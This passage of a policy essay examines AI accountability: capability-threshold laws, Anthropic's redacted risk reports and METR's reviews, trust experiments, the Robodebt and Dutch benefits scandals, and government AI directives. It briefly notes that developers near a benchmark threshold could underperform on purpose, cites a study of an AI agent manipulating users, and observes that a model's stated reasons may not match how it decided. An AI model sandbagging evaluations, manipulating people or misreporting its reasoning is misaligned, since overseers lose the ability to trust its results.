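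- **Scores on tests of ability.** Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. A law could cover any model above a set score. Developers would learn whether the law applied only after training, however, and those near the line would have a reason to do badly on purpose.

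SB 53 already places heavier duties on companies with higher revenue. California could drop the computation requirement for companies with revenue above $500 million that develop general AI models. This would extend the law to Anthropic's smaller models, but not to a dangerous model from a small laboratory.

### What Anthropic published, and what METR saw

A company can comply with a disclosure law and still reveal little. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered how much AI was speeding up its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed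 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public statement was defensible, but it left out Anthropic's uncertainty. A legislator who read it might conclude that the company was well below a doubling. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they publish about their models, would be unlikely to capture this omission because Anthropic did publish an answer.

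In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were not precise enough. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

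METR's reviewers needed private information for much of this work, and they could not share most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The reviewers were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, and they listed the important evidence they could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outside experts, who cannot examine this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

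### Reasons to withhold, and who else could look

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is another example of the appropriability problem. An account of which AI tools save researchers the most time would be very valuable to a competitor, and Anthropic would get nothing like a patent in return for publishing it.

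The reason has some force even for people who distrust the company. Someone who wants frontier AI to advance more slowly should not want every laboratory to learn how the fastest one speeds up its research. Security is another reason for some secrecy. If a developer published the prompts that made its model help with a virus, terrorists could use them as well as biosecurity researchers. The developer could instead publish how often the model failed and give the prompts only to people who need them.

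But a company knows what would embarrass it when it decides what to withhold, and readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an awkward result. METR's earlier reviews suggest that an outsider can help. METR (2025) found the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage justified on balance, and for Opus 4.6 it read five passages withheld from the public. Its November assessment concerned how Anthropic builds new models, which may explain why the company withheld so much more.

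Supporters of disclosure laws argue that the public does not need to see everything if regulators or auditors can. Under this arrangement the company keeps its secrets, but the auditor must be free to report its conclusion and how much of that conclusion rests on evidence nobody else can see. METR had that freedom under terms it agreed with Anthropic.

Such an arrangement is fragile when it depends on the company's consent. Duball reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been the company's contact with METR and another auditor, Redwood Research, for their reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies. Whether or not they had, the firings may make other employees hesitate to answer auditors' questions.

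Regulators do not automatically see more than the public. Bonta had to use a subpoena to get further details about OpenAI's security, and he could do so only because the attack was already public. A state office also needs staff who can understand what developers send it, and the companies pay such people far more than a state can.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators from several organisations, who would verify such figures. This would reduce the reliance on METR's judgement, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

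California law does not yet require anyone to accept an auditor, but Moses describes two newer statutes that prepare for such a requirement. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due in May 2027. A developer that passes such an audit can cite it in court if someone later sues over harm, though the audit does not settle the case. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029.

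## Whether accountability wins public trust, and trust brings adoption

Canada's strategy assumes that accountability makes people trust AI, and that people who trust AI use it more. Accountability raises adoption this way only if both steps work. If an audit rule led ten people in every hundred to trust a product, and one in five of those began to use it, the rule would add two users per hundred people. Researchers have mostly studied the two steps separately, and they have better evidence for the first.

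### Experiments on approval and explanation

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine taking a rash to a clinic where AI would make the first diagnosis. Each person made six choices, each between two visits that differed at random in how well the AI performed, who had approved it, what data its developers had used, and whether a clinician was present.

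Approval by the Food and Drug Administration made people 11.1 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Since everyone had to pick one visit from each pair, people chose approved AI about 56% of the time and unapproved AI about 44%. Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous private hospital group, had the same effect, while certification by a local hospital added 7.8 points and a clinician's presence added 18.4. Ratings of trust in the diagnosis followed a similar pattern.

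This is good evidence that independent approval raises trust, and that the approval can come from a respected private body as well as a government. But performance mattered more. People were 32.5 points more likely to choose AI that outperformed specialists than AI that did worse than a general practitioner, a larger difference than the effects of all three kinds of approval combined. Every visit in the experiment involved AI, so it shows which AI patients prefer, but not whether approval would persuade someone who wants no AI at all.

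Explanation can raise trust too. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, had 600 people in Singapore grade imaginary AI companies. A company that fully explained its technology scored 1.8 points higher than one that explained nothing. Following international standards instead of internal ones added 0.6 points, and technology that could handle many complex situations added only 0.1. The participants, many of them probably students, rewarded the company for offering an explanation they never saw, and a company with a bad product could make the same offer.

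People care whether they can challenge the AI their government uses. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of how officials handle taxes, welfare claims and bail. Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale when the descriptions said AI made routine work more efficient. Trust fell below the level for human officials when the descriptions added that people could not easily understand or contest the AI's decisions, or that officials would come to depend on it. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read one of these warnings wanted the state to use less AI.

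The British experiment shows that missing safeguards reduce trust once people hear about them. It does not show that adding safeguards would restore trust, because no participants read about AI with a working right of appeal. Advertising a right of appeal also reminds people that the government's software makes mistakes, which could reduce trust.

A label has less effect when people don't know what it means. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" did not change how 478 people judged specific situations, though it made the system seem easier to use and more benevolent. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites other studies in which labels had no effect on trust, but also research in which seals of approval helped shopping websites. Canada's new "Trusted AI" certificate will start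 without a reputation like the Mayo Clinic's.

### When disclosure lowers trust

People who admit to using AI are usually trusted less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust fell even when people said a human had checked the work, or when disclosure was compulsory. The researchers think this is because people see the use of AI as less legitimate. In a study described in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), news readers also had less trust in articles labelled as AI-generated, even though they rated them accurate and fair.

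Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. If, for example, a designer loses 20% of a client's trust by admitting it and 40% by being exposed, silence preserves more trust on average when the chance of exposure is below one half. Designers who expect to escape notice therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI, and a voluntary disclosure rule would mostly penalise the honest ones. The EU's duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system removes that choice, but it may also make some people less willing to use the system.

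These experiments tested the effect of a person admitting to using AI, not the effect of a published safety report or an audit, so they are weak evidence against laws like California's SB 53.

Lower trust can also be the right result. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) distinguishes high trust from "calibrated" trust, which matches what AI can reliably do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed an AI agent's attempts to manipulate people. Users who saw the warnings rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among users who did not. A disclosure rule that similarly lowered trust in a manipulative product would reduce adoption and serve the public well.

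The same experiment suggests why honest developers might want their rivals to be accountable. By the end, after the researchers had told everyone about the agent's true incentive, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups. A company may therefore lose customers because of another company's bad product.

### What people want from regulation

Polls show strong support for regulating AI, but wanting a rule is different from trusting AI more once the rule exists. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, although the difference in China was too small to be statistically reliable. Those who trusted technology companies or their government were neither more nor less likely to support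 regulation.

Greenberg's *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* reports a poll of 3,513 UK residents in which 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. This comes closer to a claim about trust, but people often predict their own reactions poorly. Also, a law can hardly reassure people who have never heard of it, unless it makes products work better. In a survey of 1,001 Germans, 72% had never heard of the EU AI Act and 68% lacked confidence in government policy on AI, according to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*.

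Trust in regulators also depends on who is in office. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively in February 2026. Since 2024, that share had fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans and risen 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats. Both groups lived under the same AI rules, but the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

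### Trust and use across countries

People tend to be keener on using AI in countries where more of them trust it. In a November 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman, 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in the UK and 32% in the United States, according to *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025). Edelman's *Insights for Technology Sector* (2025) reports that 54% of Chinese respondents embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it, while 17% of US respondents embraced it and 49% rejected it.

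Use of AI at work also tends to be higher where trust is higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than 80% of employees in China and India used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, and most of them trusted it. In most North American and European countries, about half used it and 40% to 48% trusted it.

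The comparison is weaker than it looks. The survey was online, so it probably overrepresented young, urban and educated people in poorer countries. Stanford HAI also cites data on whole populations, in which people in richer countries use AI more. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* found similar levels of trust in the two countries but very different levels of use.

Using AI may also lead people to trust it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that people with more experience of AI consistently trust it more. Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2025) reports that trust in the United States is 37 points higher among people who have used generative AI to help them understand complex ideas. People who already trusted AI may simply have tried it more often. But if use does build trust, a useful product could win more of it than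 a certificate.

High trust does not require democratic accountability, so a government that wants only high trust ratings could use China as a model as easily as Canada. Kiss (2025) found that people in more democratic countries trust and accept AI less, even after allowing for social differences and knowledge of AI. People in autocracies may hide their doubts from pollsters, and people in democracies may hear more about AI's failures from a free press.

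People abroad seem to value European rules. Stanford HAI reports that across 25 countries surveyed by Pew Research Center, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This partly supports Nguyen's argument that trusted institutions attract foreign buyers. But American companies still lead EU companies in AI, so trust in a regulator has not been enough to create an industry.

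### Rising use without trust

People have adopted AI quickly while distrusting it. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In the United States, 44% of adults now use ChatGPT, more than double the share in 2023, though Gottfried and colleagues reworded the question this year. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

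Adults under 30 show the gap between trust and use most clearly. They use AI more than older people and are also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. The two can be consistent. A student who believes that AI will destroy jobs can still use it to summarise a chapter, because refusing would save no jobs and she can check the summary.

Among Americans who do not use chatbots, 60% say lack of interest is a major reason they don't. Concerns about privacy and accuracy come next, so accountability might persuade some non-users. But only 5% of non-users say they are highly likely to use a chatbot within a year. Casual adoption seems to depend more on whether a product is useful than on whether people trust its maker.

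### Hospitals, banks and agencies

A hospital that lets AI decide which patients can wait takes a much larger risk than a student who uses it to summarize a text, because patients may die and the hospital has to answer for it. Banks that use AI to refuse loans and agencies that use it to stop benefits face similar risks.

Suppose the AI would save the hospital $2 million a year, but managers think there is a 3% chance each year of a failure costing $100 million. The expected loss is $3 million a year, so they decline. If an independent test convinced them that the true chance was 1%, the expected loss would fall to $1 million, and they would buy the system as long as testing added less than $1 million a year to the price. If the test showed a 4% risk, they would be right to decline.

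The effect of accountability on adoption also depends on who pays for a failure. A law that made the developer bear half of the $100 million would cut the hospital's expected loss to $1.5 million. The hospital might then buy without any test, unless the developer raised its price by more than the remaining $500,000 or refused to sell to hospitals. A law that increased only the hospital's penalties would make the hospital more cautious.

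The surveys of trust and use do not measure decisions like this. A nurse who drafts an email with a chatbot counts as using AI at work even if her hospital forbids AI in diagnosis. Nguyen argues that products without assurance reach "adoption ceilings", and cites businesses' bans on OpenClaw. He also believes most organisations know less about how frontier AI behaves than about where their office furniture comes from. Both points are plausible, but bans on one insecure product do not show how many organisations are holding back, or that audits would change their minds. The Canadian firms that saw no use for AI had a reason other than lack of assurance for not adopting it.

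*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, concedes that a label matters only when market conditions and public policy give it force. An insurer might charge less to cover a certified system, or a health ministry might refuse to pay for an uncertified one. In both cases certification would increase adoption even if patients never heard of it. Accountability could therefore increase adoption by organisations through contracts and insurance, without changing public trust.

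### Whether weak accountability causes a backlash

Even if trust does little for adoption today, distrust could lead to harsher limits later. Nguyen warns that without assurance, legislators will act hastily after a catastrophe and impose far higher costs.

The Hugging Face attack partly fits his warning, because it fell outside California's reporting rules and Governor Newsom sought tougher ones two months later. But a frightening incident can increase demand for rules even in a closely supervised industry. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where prominent events strongly affect opinions on regulation. American nuclear plants already needed federal licences before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the public still turned against nuclear power afterwards.

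The state lawsuits against OpenAI are more closely connected to accountability. Tech Policy Press reported that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. If the allegations are true, independent testing might have revealed the problem earlier. But the states are asking courts to hold a company responsible for past harm, which is what many defenders of speed recommend instead of new rules. The suits would support the backlash argument only if they led to restrictions that earlier testing would have made unnecessary.

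Local opposition to data centres probably has more to do with other grievances. The centres need land, water and a lot of electricity, and a safety report will not reassure a resident who fears a higher power bill. Greater openness might help if a council had negotiated with a developer in secret, but that is a matter of planning law. Some voters may also oppose a data centre because they have no other way to vote against AI. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, about two thirds of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

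Fear for jobs is another cause of distrust that audits cannot remove. Stanford HAI cites a survey in which 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. According to Edelman, half of employees who feel AI has made their jobs more secure embrace its growing use, compared with 21% of those who feel it has made their jobs less secure. Users might be angrier about a thoroughly tested system that takes their jobs than about a faulty one that doesn't.

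For a similar reason, the November elections are weak evidence of a backlash. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Even if the new Congress passes strict AI rules, it will owe its majority mostly to voters' views on other subjects.

### What a staggered rollout could show

A government could test both steps by introducing an audit requirement in stages. Suppose 60 hospitals want to use AI to sort emergency patients. The health ministry draws lots and requires 20 to have their systems audited in 2027, 20 in 2028 and 20 in 2029. In 2027, researchers compare the audited hospitals with the 40 still waiting.

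They would also have staff at the audited hospitals tell a random half of patients about the audit. If 70% of those patients accepted the AI's involvement, compared with 64% of the others, hearing about the audit would have raised acceptance by six points. Both groups would have the same system, so improvements to the software could not explain the difference. The researchers should also check whether patients trust the AI less when they hear about a bad audit. If they trust it just as much, hearing about an audit raises trust regardless of what the audit found.

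The comparison between hospitals would measure adoption by organisations. If 12 of the 20 audited hospitals (60%) extended AI to another department within a year, but only 8 of the 40 others (20%) did, the audit might have reassured managers, satisfied insurers or led developers to fix faults. Researchers would need interviews and insurance records to tell these causes apart.

The backlash argument is harder to test because no government can assign accidents at random. Researchers could compare states that had different AI laws before the same incident, and see whether those with stronger accountability laws passed fewer bans afterwards. But legislators in California, New York and Illinois, the states with frontier AI laws, were already more willing to regulate AI, so they might pass more restrictions after an incident even if their earlier laws had calmed the public.

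## Whether due process slows governments that use AI

Critics of procedure have good evidence that it can slow government down. But cases in Australia and the Netherlands show that automated decisions can harm people when governments don't provide enough notice, reasons or review.

### The case against procedure

*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019), by a law professor who wants government to do more, is the best-known criticism of procedure. It argues that American agencies face so many legal formalities that they struggle to do their jobs. In the 1970s, judges began to expect agencies to disclose their evidence for a proposed rule and answer every important comment on it. In 1981 the White House began reviewing the costs and benefits of major rules, and in the 1990s Congress required those rules to wait 60 days before taking effect. Each step seemed reasonable, but together they can stop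 an agency from acting.

Bagley thinks these steps frequently help the powerful interests that lawyers often say they protect against, because using a procedure takes time, money and expertise. He cites a study of 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution in which industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups sent 4%. Companies also use the Freedom of Information Act far more than journalists do, often to learn about competitors or to resell the data. Regulated companies and their trade associations brought 66 of the 106 reported challenges to federal rules that Bagley counted in two Washington courts in 2015 and 2016.

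He accepts that procedures have benefits and calls the choice between them an "optimization problem" in which efficiency, legal rights and public accountability compete. He complains that lawyers add procedures with little evidence of how they affect that balance, so he wants lawyers to treat new procedures with suspicion and cut back old ones.

Bagley's evidence is mostly about how agencies write general rules. A chemical company can use each extra step to delay a rule for years, but a person who has lost her disability benefit rarely has the lawyers to cause similar delays. His case against long rule-making is therefore much stronger than any case against telling her why she lost the benefit.

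Writers in the "abundance" movement, who want government to build more and faster, have taken up his argument, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center. Two of them, Jennifer Pahlka and Andrew Greenway, write of a "tyranny of tiny decisions", in which officials add one sensible precaution after another until the programme barely works. An agency that wants a chatbot to help staff draft letters might need separate reviews of privacy, security, purchasing and AI risk. If each review takes two months and they run one after another, staff wait eight months for the chatbot. Running all four at the same time would cut the wait to two months.

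### Reports that pile up

Much of this criticism relied on anecdotes until a Stanford team measured one kind of procedure, the duty of state agencies to write reports. *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States* (Ho, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) reports about 47,000 such duties, found with an AI tool that searched more than 500 million words of state law. California had about 700 in 2000 and about 3,800 by November 2025. AI transparency rules contributed to this increase, including a requirement to inventory the state's own high-risk automated decision systems.

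Few people can read everything that agencies report. Maryland's agencies produced 41,871 pages in fiscal year 2023. Reading them all would take a legislator between 3.5 and 14 weeks of full-time work, and the legislature sits for only 13 weeks. California agencies may never have filed about 30% of their recurring reports. In 2023, a report from San Francisco's planning department overstated evictions by about 40%, and nobody noticed.

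A report's total cost is a poor guide to whether it should be cut. California's report on jet fuel costs $2,251 a quarter and gets five downloads a year, or about $1,800 per download. The state's annual technology plan costs $871,700, but people downloaded it more than 31,000 times in eight months, or about $28 per download. Downloads are a crude measure too, since a single reader may be a journalist who uses the report to expose a fraud. Ho and colleagues reject wholesale cuts and recommend that legislators estimate the cost of each new report and set a date for the requirement to expire.

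These reports provide transparency, mostly to legislators, but do not give anyone a hearing. A state could drop hundreds of them without weakening any citizen's right to challenge a decision.

### The Pentagon's 30 days

In January 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the latest AI models be in use within 30 days of their public release, according to Enow's *The 30-Day problem*. Government purchasing can take years, a serious handicap when AI models change so fast. If developers release a new generation every four months and approval takes a year, soldiers would always be three generations behind. With a 30-day approval, they would have the newest model for three months out of every four.

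Enow warns that democracies could respond to competition by dropping the checks that distinguish them from their rivals, and argues that quick deployment has also hurt autocracies. China's Covid-tracking apps wrongly confined people to lockdown, and they had no effective way to challenge the result.

Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how much work officials have already done. If they have approved a use, such as summarising maintenance records, and have tests for it, they can run a new model through those tests in days. If they are considering the use for the first time, a month leaves little time to learn how the model fails, and the deadline gives them a reason not to look for failures.

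Much military AI also raises no question of due process. An AI assistant for mechanics, for example, needs testing but not an appeals process. The Pentagon's deadline is therefore a poor model for a welfare agency, whose software can take away someone's income.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Its software took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnightly amounts, and compared these with what the person had reported each fortnight.

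The method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The software would show A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits, although she had correctly reported earning nothing.

She then had to prove the software wrong. If she could not explain the difference, perhaps because she no longer had her payslips, the department declared a debt and could take it from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people needed records that were many years old.

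Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Beach (2026) gave these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". He also noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

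Australians had a right of appeal. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled that averaged income could not establish a debt, and government lawyers had also advised that the method was unlawful. But officials did not apply the rulings to other cases, so a successful appeal might cancel one person's debt while the department kept sending the same demand to others. The tribunal and the ombudsman did little to hinder the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a rushed launch, little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that it was illegal.

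The scheme was supposed to save money, but it cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, and saved about A$406 million. The net loss was A$565 million, according to Royal Commission figures that the minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The inquiry had a budget of about A$30 million. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. That would bring the net loss to about A$1.1 billion.

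The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it called for a clear path to review, a plain explanation on departmental websites, published business rules that independent experts could examine, and a body with the power to audit the systems. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish first-level rulings that raise important points of law, so that one person's successful appeal could help others.

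### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters for more than a decade. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to score new childcare benefit claims by their risk of error. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Staff checked the claims with the highest scores but did not see why the model had scored them highly, so they had little basis for questioning the scores.

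The harm came from how officials then treated parents. Under a strict reading of the law, a parent who had received €10,000 but lacked a receipt for €100 of her childcare costs might have to repay the whole benefit. Officials often did not tell parents what was missing, and some parents who asked for their files received pages with most of the text blacked out.

Parents could go to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families, but the practice continued. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also blamed legislators and judges. The government resigned the next month.

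The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, which comes to €1.2 billion before any payment for larger losses. Estimates of the full cost of putting things right have passed €5 billion.

Both systems were simple by today's standards. Robodebt matched two datasets and divided a number, and the Dutch model scored forms. Because Robodebt applied the same wrong formula to everyone, a lawyer could find the error by reading the rule. A modern language model might treat two similar claims differently because of how the applicants worded them, and the reasons it writes may not describe how it reached its answer. Publishing the rule would reveal less about such a model, so agencies would need to rely more on testing.

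### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, tries to match the amount of procedure to the possible harm. Before a federal agency uses software to make or support a decision about someone, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The questions cover the kind of decision, the people it affects, the data, and the agency's precautions. The score puts the system at one of four levels. As first issued, the directive set these duties:

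| Level | Likely effect of a decision | Explanation | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little, brief and reversible | General account of common results | Software alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | On request, after a refusal | Software alone |
| III | High and hard to reverse | With every refusal | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | With every refusal | A person makes the final decision |

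Notice requirements also become stricter. At Levels III and IV, the agency must publish a plain-language description of how the system works and the data used to train it. Systems at Level II and above need outside expert review, and Level IV systems originally needed approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending. At every level, people must be able to challenge decisions.

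This design addresses much of Bagley's complaint, because a low-risk system faces few duties. Its weakness is that agencies score their own systems. An agency that reports enough precautions can deduct 15% from a system's risk score, so a system that scored 56% would fall below the 50% line, from Level III to Level II. Software could then refuse claims without a person making the final decision, even if nobody outside the agency had checked the precautions.

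Compliance is hard to judge. In November 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 federal AI systems, when agencies had published only a few dozen impact assessments. That gap overstates non-compliance, because many of the listed systems make no decisions about people and the directive originally exempted older ones. There is also little evidence on whether the directive causes delays. Canada's immigration department has used software to sort visitor visa applications and approve the eligibility of routine ones, while leaving refusals to officers, so the directive has not prevented large-scale automation. This arrangement also gives applicants faster decisions and leaves officers more time for the decisions most likely to hurt someone.

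### Federal AI in the United States

American agencies follow rules that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The rules apply mainly to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who run it and make sure a person can intervene. They must also offer people human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to put these safeguards in place. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must record the reasons.

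The Biden administration's earlier version also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The 2025 rules have no such general duty. This weakens the right to appeal, because a veteran who does not know that software scored her claim cannot easily argue that the software was wrong.

Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI, which listed about 700 uses in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. At 11 agencies that the Government Accountability Office examined, uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. About one in six of the uses listed for 2024 could affect rights or safety, so the strictest requirements did not apply to most federal AI. Officials gave many of the sensitive systems up to an extra year to comply, which let them keep running but delayed the protections.

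This growth makes it unlikely that the rules halted federal AI, though agencies might have adopted more without them. Some of the increase may also reflect better record-keeping. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses, so the public inventories will not show whether the 30-day demand is working.

Other countries' registers have larger gaps. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) reports that the Dutch public register contained only 5% of the AI systems that government bodies had reported to auditors. Britain's register still had few entries years after its launch, even though using the transparency standard had become mandatory. In a 2024 survey of 87 British government bodies, 37% used AI and about 70% were testing or planning it. A register that agencies barely fill in is unlikely to be the main reason for slow adoption, and the paper also points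 to financial and logistical problems.

### Cheap checks and wasted time

Testing a small sample by hand before launch is probably the cheapest way to catch an error like Robodebt's. Suppose a fifth of the debts an agency plans to claim are wrong. If staff check 50 random cases against payslips, the chance that they find no error is:

0.8<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000

The check would take a few days. A written legal opinion before launch is also cheap, provided that officials cannot bury it.

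Giving people time to respond also costs little. At 5% interest, waiting another 30 days to collect an average Robodebt would have cost the government about A$17, or A$7 million for all 433,000 people. If one person in ten had asked for a human review costing A$500, that would have added about A$22 million. Together, the delay and the reviews would have cost about A$29 million, or about 5% of the scheme's net loss before the latest settlement.

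Human review is much less useful when the reviewer cannot see the reasons or overrule the result, as the Dutch case shows. An official who approves 200 scores an hour has 18 seconds for each, so the review takes up staff time but catches only the most obvious mistakes. Agencies can let software approve routine claims and use the time saved to examine refusals more closely. They can also drop reports that nobody uses, stop asking for the same information on several forms, and skip a second full review when only the model has changed and the old tests still apply.

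Secrecy makes errors harder to catch, though agencies sometimes have a reason for it. France's family benefits agency refused to release its scoring code, saying this would "give fraudsters the keys". Dutch officials also kept secret the indicators in SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud, until a court struck it down in 2020, partly because it was opaque. As with developers' safety tests, an agency could show such details only to an auditor and publish the error rates.

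Even full disclosure helps few people if nobody has the means to use it, as happened with Idaho's records on criminal justice algorithms. O'Shaughnessy recommends more money and technical staff for consumer protection agencies and civil rights offices. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also asked the government to consider the public value of legal aid and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding. A legal centre that wins a ruling can help far more people than its own clients if the tribunal publishes the ruling and the department has to apply it to every similar debt.

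## Legal limits on government power over AI companies

Notice, reasons and an independent hearing might have stopped Robodebt, and the same safeguards protect companies. An AI developer can quickly lose customers if a minister calls it dangerous, so it needs a way to challenge that claim. This need became urgent in 2026, when the American government tried to exclude Anthropic from federal work.

### How discretion could deter investment

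A company has reason to hold back when officials can change its legal position without published criteria or review. Suppose it can spend $100 million on a product that will bring in $150 million, but sees a 20% chance that officials will ban the product within a year. If it invests now, its expected profit is:

0.8 × 150 − 100 = $20 million

If it waits a year, it loses $10 million in sales but invests only if officials leave the product alone:

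0.8 × (150 − 10 − 100) = $32 million

A company that expects to learn how the government will treat its investment waits, even if investing now would be profitable. A published rule would remove the reason to wait. If officials can change their minds at any time, the company learns little by waiting a year, and it must either accept the risk or stay out.

Officials also gain leverage once a company has spent money it cannot get back. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million adapting its software for one agency and expects $15 million in return. The agency then demands unpaid extra work that will cost the start-up $12 million. The start-up agrees because keeping $3 million of the payment is better than getting nothing, but it loses $7 million overall. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a founder who expects it won't bid. Enforceable contracts and independent courts reduce the risk.

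A government can also be vulnerable to an AI company it depends on. For example, an army may plan its operations with one company's model, and that company may later object to how the army uses it.

Officials also argue that security threats develop faster than agencies can write rules or courts can decide cases. An agency may need a year to write a rule, while a new model can find flaws in software faster than defenders can repair them. American law already lets the government act before a hearing in some emergencies. For example, it may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before hearing from the group, because a warning would give the group time to move it. It is harder to settle who decides that an emergency exists, and on what evidence.

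### Anthropic's refusal

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company held a Top Secret clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

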